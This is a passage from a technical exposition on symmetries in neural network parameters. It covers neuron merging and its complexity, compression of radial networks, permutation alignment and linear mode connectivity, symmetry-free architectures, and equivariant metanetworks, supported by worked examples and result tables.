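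With a single input, each neuron is a point in a plane, with its incoming weight and bias as coordinates. Finding the best grouping is like covering the points with as few squares of side 2ε as possible. Farrugia-Roberts proved that deciding whether the proximate rank is below a given number is NP-complete, so no fast algorithm can solve every case unless P = NP. The proof uses points arranged like a circuit that encodes a logic puzzle, and trained networks may be much easier cases. Even when the simple algorithm isn't optimal, a low result proves that a smaller network lies nearby, though one may also exist when the result is high.

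An approximate merge can change the function more when the neuron has more inputs. Suppose the inputs lie between −1 and 1, and we replace a tanh neuron's incoming weights and bias with a neighbour's, each of which differs by at most 0.001. If the neuron's outgoing weight is 1, the output changes by at most 0.003 with two inputs and at most 0.785 with 784 inputs. The actual change is usually smaller because the differences partly cancel, but in a wide network, a small difference in each weight does little to guarantee a small change in the output.

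Farrugia-Roberts cites a 2021 study by Stephen Casper and colleagues, which found that trained networks had many neurons with weak or correlated outputs, and that removing or merging these neurons had no large effect on performance. This does not show that the weights were close to a reducible setting, because two neurons with very different weights can respond identically to every digit image if their weights differ only on pixels that are always black. Farrugia-Roberts leaves open how much of the compressibility of trained networks comes from nearby reducible settings.

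*Spectral structural distortion reveals redundant neurons in neural networks* (2026) also looks for redundancy in the neurons' responses. It builds one graph of the relations between neurons from a layer's recorded values before the activation, and another from the values after it. It then removes the neurons that contribute least to the difference between the two graphs. The paper applies this method to conventional networks, transformers and large language models. The smaller network generally only approximates the original, because the method selects neurons that matter little on the sampled data.

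### Radial networks

Networks with radial activations have a symmetry that lets neurons be removed exactly at every weight setting. A radial activation multiplies a layer's whole vector of sums by a factor that depends only on the vector's length. One version leaves vectors of length 1 or more unchanged and sets shorter ones to zero. One can therefore rotate a hidden layer and undo the rotation in the next layer's weights, which ReLU does not allow in general.

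*Universal approximation and model compression for radial neural networks* (Ganev, van Laarhoven and Walters, 2021) uses rotations to make layers narrower. Suppose a layer with three neurons receives one input x and computes the sums (3x, 4x, 2). A rotation turns this vector into (5x, 0, 2). Both vectors have the same length (√29 at x = 1), so the activation multiplies them by the same factor. The middle entry is zero for every x and stays zero after the activation, so we can delete that neuron. With one output, this shrinks the network from 10 parameters to 7.

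In general, a layer that receives k numbers produces sums built from k weight vectors and one bias vector. These sums lie in a space of at most k + 1 dimensions, so k + 1 neurons are enough. The algorithm uses a standard matrix factorization called QR to find a rotation that makes the surplus neurons always zero, deletes them, and moves on to the next layer. In a network with one input, one output, and hidden layers of 8, 16 and 8 neurons, it reduces the hidden layers to 2, 3 and 4 neurons and the parameter count from 305 to 34.

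Even here, treating rotated networks as equivalent accounts for only part of the reduction. Rotations of the three hidden layers have 28 + 120 + 28 = 176 independent angles, and removing these leaves 129 dimensions. The count falls further because the weights on the outputs of the always-zero neurons have no effect and can be deleted.

Ganev and colleagues checked the method on a network with hidden layers of 6 and 7 neurons, reducing them to 2 and 3. The outputs before and after compression differed by about 10⁻⁸ on average, which is rounding error. They also compressed a larger network from 11,554 parameters to 100 before training. The compressed network reached the target loss in 15 seconds instead of 31.

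Compressing a network before training does not generally give the same result as compressing it afterwards. A training step on the small network corresponds to a step on the rotated large one, followed by setting certain weights back to zero. The full network can use those weights during training and may reach a lower loss in fewer passes through the data.

The method also requires a layer to have at least two more neurons than the previous layer has left after its own reduction. A radial network with 784 input pixels and hidden layers of 100 neurons would keep every neuron.

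## Aligning, training and reading networks with the symmetries removed

Reordering neurons doesn't reduce the number of dimensions, but it matters a great deal when we combine two trained networks. Training starts from random weights, so the fifth neuron of one network usually plays a different role from the fifth neuron of another. Averaging the two networks' weights therefore mixes unrelated neurons, and the result usually performs badly. If the average performs well after the neurons are matched, the networks may have found similar solutions.

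### The straight line between two networks

Let θ_A and θ_B be the trained weights of two networks with the same architecture. The straight line between them consists of the points (1 − t)θ_A + tθ_B for t between 0 and 1. The barrier is the largest amount by which the loss at a point on this line exceeds the average of the losses at the two ends, weighted by 1 − t and t. *Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity* (2023) defines linear mode connectivity as the error staying nearly constant along the line.

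According to Lim and colleagues, Rahim Entezari and colleagues conjectured in 2021 that independently trained networks generally have this property once one accounts for all permutations. If so, some reordering of the second network's neurons should remove the barrier.

In some linear networks, two minima can be connected only after permuting the hidden neurons of one of them. Suppose a network computes W₂W₁x with square matrices, and the correct output is x itself. Every perfect fit then has W₂ = W₁⁻¹. The determinant of W₁ can be positive or negative but not zero, so no continuous path of perfect fits leads from one sign to the other. Swapping two hidden neurons exchanges two rows of W₁, which reverses the sign. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) proves that a suitable permutation always makes it possible to connect two minima in linear networks of this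 type. The path may be curved, so the result is weaker than the conjecture.

### Matching neurons by their weights

Samuel Ainsworth, Jonathan Hayase and Siddhartha Srinivasa presented three alignment algorithms in *Git Re-Basin* (2022). The one known as weight matching looks for the ordering of network B that brings its weights closest to those of network A. It needs no data:

1. Choose one hidden layer and keep the order of all the others fixed.
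2. For each neuron in A and each neuron in B, multiply their corresponding weights and biases, incoming and outgoing, and add up the products. This gives a score for the pair.
3. Find the one-to-one pairing of neurons with the highest total score, a standard problem known as linear assignment.
4. Reorder B's layer to match, then go on to another layer.
5. Stop when no layer changes any more.

The highest score gives the smallest distance because ‖θ_A − θ_B‖² = ‖θ_A‖² + ‖θ_B‖² − 2θ_A·θ_B, and reordering changes only the last term. For example, let A be the 13-parameter running example and B the same network with its first two neurons swapped. The scores are:

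| | B's neuron 1 | B's neuron 2 | B's neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's neuron 1 | 0 | 10 | 7 |
| A's neuron 2 | 12 | 0 | −12 |
| A's neuron 3 | −12 | 7 | 22 |

Keeping the existing order gives a total of 22. The best pairing gives 10 + 12 + 22 = 44 and lowers the squared distance from 44 to zero.

With one hidden layer, the algorithm finds the best ordering in one step. In deeper networks, the matchings in neighbouring layers affect one another. Each step can only reduce the distance, so the algorithm stops, but it may stop at an ordering that isn't the best.

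### Where alignment worked and where it failed

*Git Re-Basin* connected large, independently trained ResNets without a barrier in seconds to minutes, but failed on thin networks. The paper concluded that permutations are necessary but not the whole explanation, and suggested that more general linear relations might connect the activations of separately trained networks.

Lim and colleagues later tested weight matching on ResNet-20 networks trained on CIFAR-10. At the standard width, alignment reduced the barrier at the midpoint from 3.29 to 2.04. Guessing evenly among ten classes gives a loss of 2.30, so the averaged network was still little better than guessing. In networks eight times as wide, alignment reduced the barrier from 2.64 to 0.51. At the standard width, raising the learning rate to its maximum over one epoch instead of 20 roughly doubled the barrier after alignment, to 4.2.

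A failure to remove the barrier doesn't refute the conjecture, because a better ordering may exist that the algorithm didn't find. Success with two networks is also weak evidence about larger groups. If we align B with A and C with A, there may still be a barrier between B and C. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) argues that the evidence supported only connections between pairs, with a different permutation for each pair. It also found that one permutation can align two networks throughout their training, or through successive rounds of pruning. Barriers among three networks decreased with width, which suggests that a single ordering for each network might be enough to remove them in some conditions.

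### Averaging networks trained on different data

Permutations don't align the neurons' scales. Suppose B is the running example with its first neuron rescaled by 2. That neuron is (1, 2, −1) → 2 in A and (2, 4, −2) → 1 in B, so the average is (1.5, 3, −1.5) → 1.5. At the input (2, 1), the averaged neuron contributes 6.75 instead of 6, so the output is 3.75 instead of 3, although A and B compute the same function.

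Deng and colleagues compared the effects of aligning permutations, scales or both. They trained convolutional networks on separate sets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, then aligned each network as closely as possible with the average of the others. For a neuron with incoming parameters u and outgoing weights v, and targets ū and v̄, the best scaling factor c minimizes ‖cu − ū‖² + ‖v/c − v̄‖². Setting the derivative to zero gives a degree-four equation in c. They limited c to between 1/32 and 32, since unrestricted rescaling can bring networks that compute different functions arbitrarily close together.

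The table gives the results for two networks, averaged over five repetitions.

| Alignment | Barrier | Loss at the midpoint | Accuracy at the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.52 | 2.23 | 17.27% |
| Scaling | 0.50 | 2.21 | 18.41% |
| Permutation | 0.00 | 1.57 | 43.57% |
| Both | 0.00 | 1.51 | 45.61% |

Aligning the scaling was almost useless by itself, but doing so after permutation had matched the neurons gave a lower loss than permutation alone in all five repetitions. Permutation had by far the larger effect, even though removing that symmetry does not reduce the number of dimensions. These networks have 113,738 parameters, 224 scaling factors and about 10³⁴⁰ orderings of their neurons.

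Deng and colleagues also averaged larger groups of networks. On MNIST, they used fully connected networks with hidden layers of 1,024 and 512 neurons and divided 10,000 images among 50, 100 or 200 networks. The table shows test accuracy in percent, with each method stopped at the point in training where its validation loss was lowest.

| | MNIST, 50 networks | MNIST, 200 networks | CIFAR-10, 2 networks | CIFAR-10, 10 networks |
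|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single networks, on average | 79.24 | 62.86 | 44.00 | 44.63 |
| Averaged after scaling | 11.07 | 11.46 | 19.28 | 9.95 |
| Averaged after permutation | 85.02 | 79.75 | 43.74 | 40.35 |
| Averaged after both | 85.28 | 79.96 | 45.61 | 41.54 |
| One network trained on all the images | 96.15 | 96.15 | 53.04 | 70.95 |

Averaging 200 aligned MNIST networks, each trained on 50 images, raised accuracy by 17 percentage points. On CIFAR-10, the average of ten networks did worse than a typical single network. In every case, one network trained on all the images did far better, so averaging weights captured only part of the benefit of training on the combined data.

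### Compatible solutions, different functions

Two networks can have low loss along the line between them and still compute different functions. For example, ReLU(0.9x) and ReLU(1.1x) both approximate ReLU(x), and the network halfway between them computes it exactly. There is no loss barrier between the two, but no function-preserving reordering or rescaling turns one into the other.

The CIFAR-10 averages also differed from the original networks. At the end of training, the average of two fully aligned networks had a lower loss than the individual networks (1.63 against 1.79) but classified fewer images correctly (42.77% against 47.54%). Its wrong predictions were less confident, with an average probability of 0.43 for the chosen class instead of about 0.61. If the two networks had computed the same function and been perfectly aligned, their average would have made the same predictions as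 both.

This fits the earlier comparison of 1,000 ResNet-18 networks, in which no two training runs appeared to have found the same function. Training runs still end at different points after the symmetries are removed, but in wide networks, straight lines of low loss can then often connect those points.

### Two designs without the usual symmetries

Lim and colleagues developed two network designs that prevent the symmetries in the first place. The first fixes some of each neuron's incoming weights at random values, in a different set of positions for each neuron. Suppose we fix the first neuron's weight on x₁ at 5 and the second neuron's weight on x₂ at 5. The neurons can then be swapped only if the first neuron's trainable weight on x₂ and the second neuron's trainable weight on x₁ both happen to equal 5.

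A non-zero fixed weight also prevents rescaling. In the first hidden layer, multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by c would change the fixed weight unless c = 1. In the next layer, a fixed weight from neuron i to neuron j requires c_j = c_i, and since c_i = 1, c_j must also be 1. The same argument applies to each later layer. Fixing a weight at zero wouldn't prevent rescaling, because zero multiplied by any factor is still zero.

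The second design leaves all the weights trainable and changes the activation. It replaces the vector of sums z in a layer by

η(Fz) ⊙ z,

where F is a fixed random matrix, η is the logistic function and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Each neuron's output now depends on the other sums through its own row of F, so the neurons are no longer interchangeable. Lim and colleagues proved that this activation, FiGLU, almost surely allows no permutation or rescaling to pass through it.

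Trainable parameter counts reveal little about symmetry. FiGLU networks have exactly as many trainable parameters as ordinary ones. A fixed-weight network with three hidden layers of 512 neurons has 834,570, which is 100,864 fewer than the ordinary network's 935,434. Fixing the scales of the same number of ReLU neurons would remove only 1,536 parameters.

The table gives barriers at the midpoint between two trained networks. Both networks in each pair had the same fixed numbers. Lim and colleagues aligned only the pairs in the column for aligned ordinary networks. The graph network classifies papers in a citation network.

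| Network | Ordinary | Ordinary, aligned | FiGLU | Fixed weights | Reduction in trainable parameters with fixed weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.188 | about 0 | 0.117 | −0.012 | 10.8% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 3.287 | 2.041 | 2.521 | 0.934 | 15.6% |
| ResNet-20, eight times as wide | 2.640 | 0.509 | 1.492 | 0.031 | 5.9% |
| Graph network | 1.475 | 0.269 | 0.901 | 0.095 | 2.7% |

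The fixed-weight networks connected better than aligned ordinary networks in all four cases, even though they were not unusually close together. In one set of graph networks, the barrier fell from 1.45 to 0.07, while the average distance per parameter was only about 9% smaller than between ordinary networks.

The loss also changed more simply along the straight line from initial to final weights. It never rose in any of 300 fixed-weight ResNets. It fell steadily in 87.3% of the FiGLU networks that trained successfully, compared with 26.3% of the ordinary ones.

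These results don't prove that removing the symmetries caused the good interpolation. The proof that fixed weights prevent neurons from being reordered covers weights fixed at zero, but good interpolation required fixed values much larger than the initial trainable ones. When 64 of a neuron's 512 incoming weights are fixed at a typical size of 1 and the rest start at about 0.03, the fixed weights initially contribute over 100 times as much variance to the neuron's sum as the trainable ones, so both networks in a pair begin with nearly the same features.

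Lim and colleagues tried a simpler way to break the symmetry. They fixed every neuron's bias at a different value, which should give the neurons an order. This instead raised the ResNet-20 barrier to between 3.8 and 10.6, depending on the range of the biases, so making exact swaps impossible is evidently not enough to lower it.

### Accuracy and Bayesian training without the symmetries

Lim and colleagues proved that wide four-layer networks with some weights fixed can still approximate any continuous function, provided the number of fixed weights per neuron grows slowly enough with width. Their proof uses pairs of fixed-weight layers to imitate ordinary layers. They point out that the large network therefore keeps at least as many symmetries as the smaller ordinary network it imitates, so fixing weights reduces symmetry but does not always eliminate it.

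In practice, removing the symmetries reduced accuracy somewhat. On the citation network, validation accuracy was 71.6% for ordinary graph networks, 70.1% with FiGLU and 70.06% with fixed weights. The ordinary networks overfitted much more, with a training accuracy of 84.6% against about 71% for both alternatives. Across 10,000 small CIFAR-10 classifiers of each type, test accuracy averaged 73.8% for ordinary networks and 64.0% for those with fixed weights, which had 22% fewer trainable parameters. Training also slowed as the fixed weights became larger and more numerous. Ordinary ResNets needed about 11 epochs to reach 70% training accuracy, while the most strongly altered ones needed up to 72.

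Bayesian training gave better results. Lim and colleagues approximated the posterior with a single Gaussian, which they expected to work better if the posterior had fewer equivalent peaks. On CIFAR-100, fixed weights raised the test accuracy of a batch-normalized ResNet-20 from 56.8% to 58.4%. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-110 improved from 75.7% to 77.4%, while a ResNet-20 stayed at about 82%.

Having fewer parameters does not explain the gain. After 25 epochs on CIFAR-100, the fixed-weight ResNet-20 reached 49.3%, compared with 46.8% for the ordinary one and 46.5% for an ordinary one shrunk to the same number of trainable parameters. The number of peaks may not explain it either, because a Gaussian can fit one peak and ignore its distant copies, which give the same predictions. The largest gain came from a 16-layer fully connected network, which reached 13.5% with ordinary weights and 55.2% with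 some weights fixed. The ordinary network had barely trained, so large fixed weights may simply have made a deep network easier to train.

### How symmetry can draw training towards smaller networks

Symmetries can lower the effective number of parameters through their effect on training, independently of forming the quotient. Ziyin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Parameter Symmetry Breaking and Restoration Determines the Hierarchical Learning in AI Systems*, argue that training often moves towards settings that a symmetry leaves unchanged. If the symmetry swaps two neurons, these are the settings where the two neurons are identical.

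Gradient descent cannot separate such neurons, because identical neurons with identical outgoing weights receive identical gradients. If the first two neurons of the running example start with the same four numbers, they keep matching throughout training. The network then has 9 numbers to adjust instead of 13. After we fix the scales of the two distinct neurons, 7 independent directions remain instead of 10. (The paper's informal theorem gives the remaining number as S minus the rank of the projection onto the symmetric settings. By the paper's own definition, that rank is 9 here and is itself the remaining number.)

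An ℓ₂ penalty can pull neurons into this state. If their parameters are u and v, with average m and difference d, then

‖u‖² + ‖v‖² = 2‖m‖² + ‖d‖²/2.

Bringing the neurons together while keeping their average therefore lowers the penalty. Swapping them turns d into −d without changing the loss, so a smooth loss has zero slope in d at d = 0. Near d = 0, both the loss and the penalty change with the square of d. The neurons merge unless increasing the difference between them lowers the loss by more than it raises the penalty.

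Random variation between training batches can have a similar effect. Ziyin and colleagues suggest that random motion tends to settle where the noise is weak, and that the noise acts in fewer directions at symmetric settings. They acknowledge that this explanation lacks a formal treatment.

In one experiment, a network started with very small weights, so its neurons were almost identical. The loss stayed level for long periods and fell quickly when neurons became different from one another. The timing fits the theory but doesn't show which change caused the other. In another experiment, the number of dimensions in the hidden activations stopped growing with width when training used an ℓ₂ penalty or noisy batches.

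Ziyin and colleagues conjecture that a penalty limits the number of distinct neurons in a layer, however wide the layer is, and they prove a special case. Their simplest estimate of the limit is of order γ^(−n), where γ is the strength of the penalty and n is the number of parameters per neuron. With γ = 0.01 and n = 10, this is 10²⁰, far more than any layer has. However, they report that the exponent can be made independent of n. They also infer that the VC dimension stops growing with width. That could hold for the functions training reaches under a given penalty, but the architecture can still compute the functions training doesn't reach.

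Removing the symmetries weakened this tendency. An ordinary ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 gives almost the same late-layer activations for all images of one class, which is called neural collapse. Ziyin and colleagues found that in a version without the symmetries, activations within each class still differed clearly. An architecture without symmetries may therefore use more of its parameters after training. They note that symmetry usually acts together with a penalty or noise, and that other mechanisms might produce the same effects.

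### Networks that read weights

Accounting for the symmetries directly reduces the number of trainable parameters in metanetworks, which take the weights of another network as input, for example to predict its accuracy or edit its behaviour. A metanetwork that predicts accuracy should give the same prediction for all equivalent weight settings. If it outputs new weights, reordering or rescaling the input should reorder or rescale the output in the same way, a property known as equivariance.

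Suppose a linear layer of the metanetwork takes the biases of three hidden neurons and outputs three new biases. Without restrictions, it has nine coefficients. If reordering the inputs must reorder the outputs in the same way, only two distinct coefficients remain, one for a neuron's own bias and one for the other biases. If the layer must also respect rescaling, the second coefficient has to be zero, because rescaling neuron 2 would otherwise change the new bias of neuron 1. For n neurons, the count falls from n² to 2 and then to 1. Sign flips in tanh networks have the same effect as rescaling.

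*Monomial Matrix Group Equivariant Neural Functional Networks* (Tran, Vo and colleagues, 2024) applied this to whole networks. If the network being read has L layers of weights, n₀ inputs and n_L outputs, the number of coefficients in each layer of the network reading it is proportional to (L + n₀ + n_L)² when that layer respects only the reordering of hidden neurons. When the layer also respects rescaling or sign flips, the number is proportional to L + n₀ + n_L. For three layers, two inputs and three outputs, these expressions are 64 and 8.

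The saving also limits the middle layers, where each new weight depends only on its own old value, so the metanetwork can't compare weights there. Tran, Vo and colleagues therefore added other types of layers, which hold many of the parameters. The table shows the total parameter counts for a task in which each input network stores one image and the metanetwork identifies what the image shows. HNP respects the reordering of hidden neurons. NP also treats the input and output neurons as interchangeable, which lowers its count further, and then uses position labels to tell them apart.

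| Images | NP | HNP | Monomial design |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 16 million, 33.74% | 42 million, 31.61% | 16 million, 34.23% |
| MNIST | 15 million, 69.82% | 22 million, 66.02% | 22 million, 68.43% |
| FashionMNIST | 15 million, 58.21% | 22 million, 57.43% | 20 million, 61.15% |

The monomial design was the most accurate on two of the three datasets, but it never had fewer parameters in total than NP. For predicting the accuracy of convolutional networks, Tran, Vo and colleagues report using at most half as many parameters as HNP. On tanh networks, the rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between their predicted and true accuracies was 0.939, against 0.933 for HNP. A τ of 1 means that every pair of networks is in the right order.

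*Quasi-Equivariant Metanetworks* (Tran, Guérand and colleagues, 2026) relaxes the restriction. A metanetwork that edits weights doesn't need to return the corresponding weight setting, since any equivalent one computes the same function. The paper's method therefore multiplies the output of an equivariant layer by scaling factors that a small network calculates from all the weights. The factors stay close enough to 1 to remain positive. The order of the neurons can't vary in this way, because a continuous rule can't switch between permutations.

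They tested this by predicting the accuracy of ReLU convolutional networks before and after randomly reordering the channels and rescaling them by factors between 1 and 10,000. The table gives Kendall's τ.

| Metanetwork | Original weights | Reordered and rescaled weights |
|---|---|---|
| HNP | 0.926 | 0.601 |
| NP | 0.920 | 0.884 |
| Monomial design | 0.922 | 0.920 |
| Monomial design with 68.65% more parameters | 0.923 | 0.920 |
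| Quasi-equivariant, with 3.89% more parameters | 0.926 | 0.924 |

The changes hardly affected the designs that account for scaling, but HNP lost much of its accuracy. Adding 3.89% more parameters for the scaling factors helped more than enlarging the monomial design by two thirds. On the stored images, about 3% more parameters raised accuracy from 68.43% to 70.21% for MNIST, from 34.23% to 35.32% for CIFAR-10 and from 61.15% to 62.11% for FashionMNIST. For transformers trained on MNIST, 4.54% more parameters raised τ from 0.905 to 0.911. The gains are small, but they suggest strict equivariance had removed some useful parameters along with the redundant ones.
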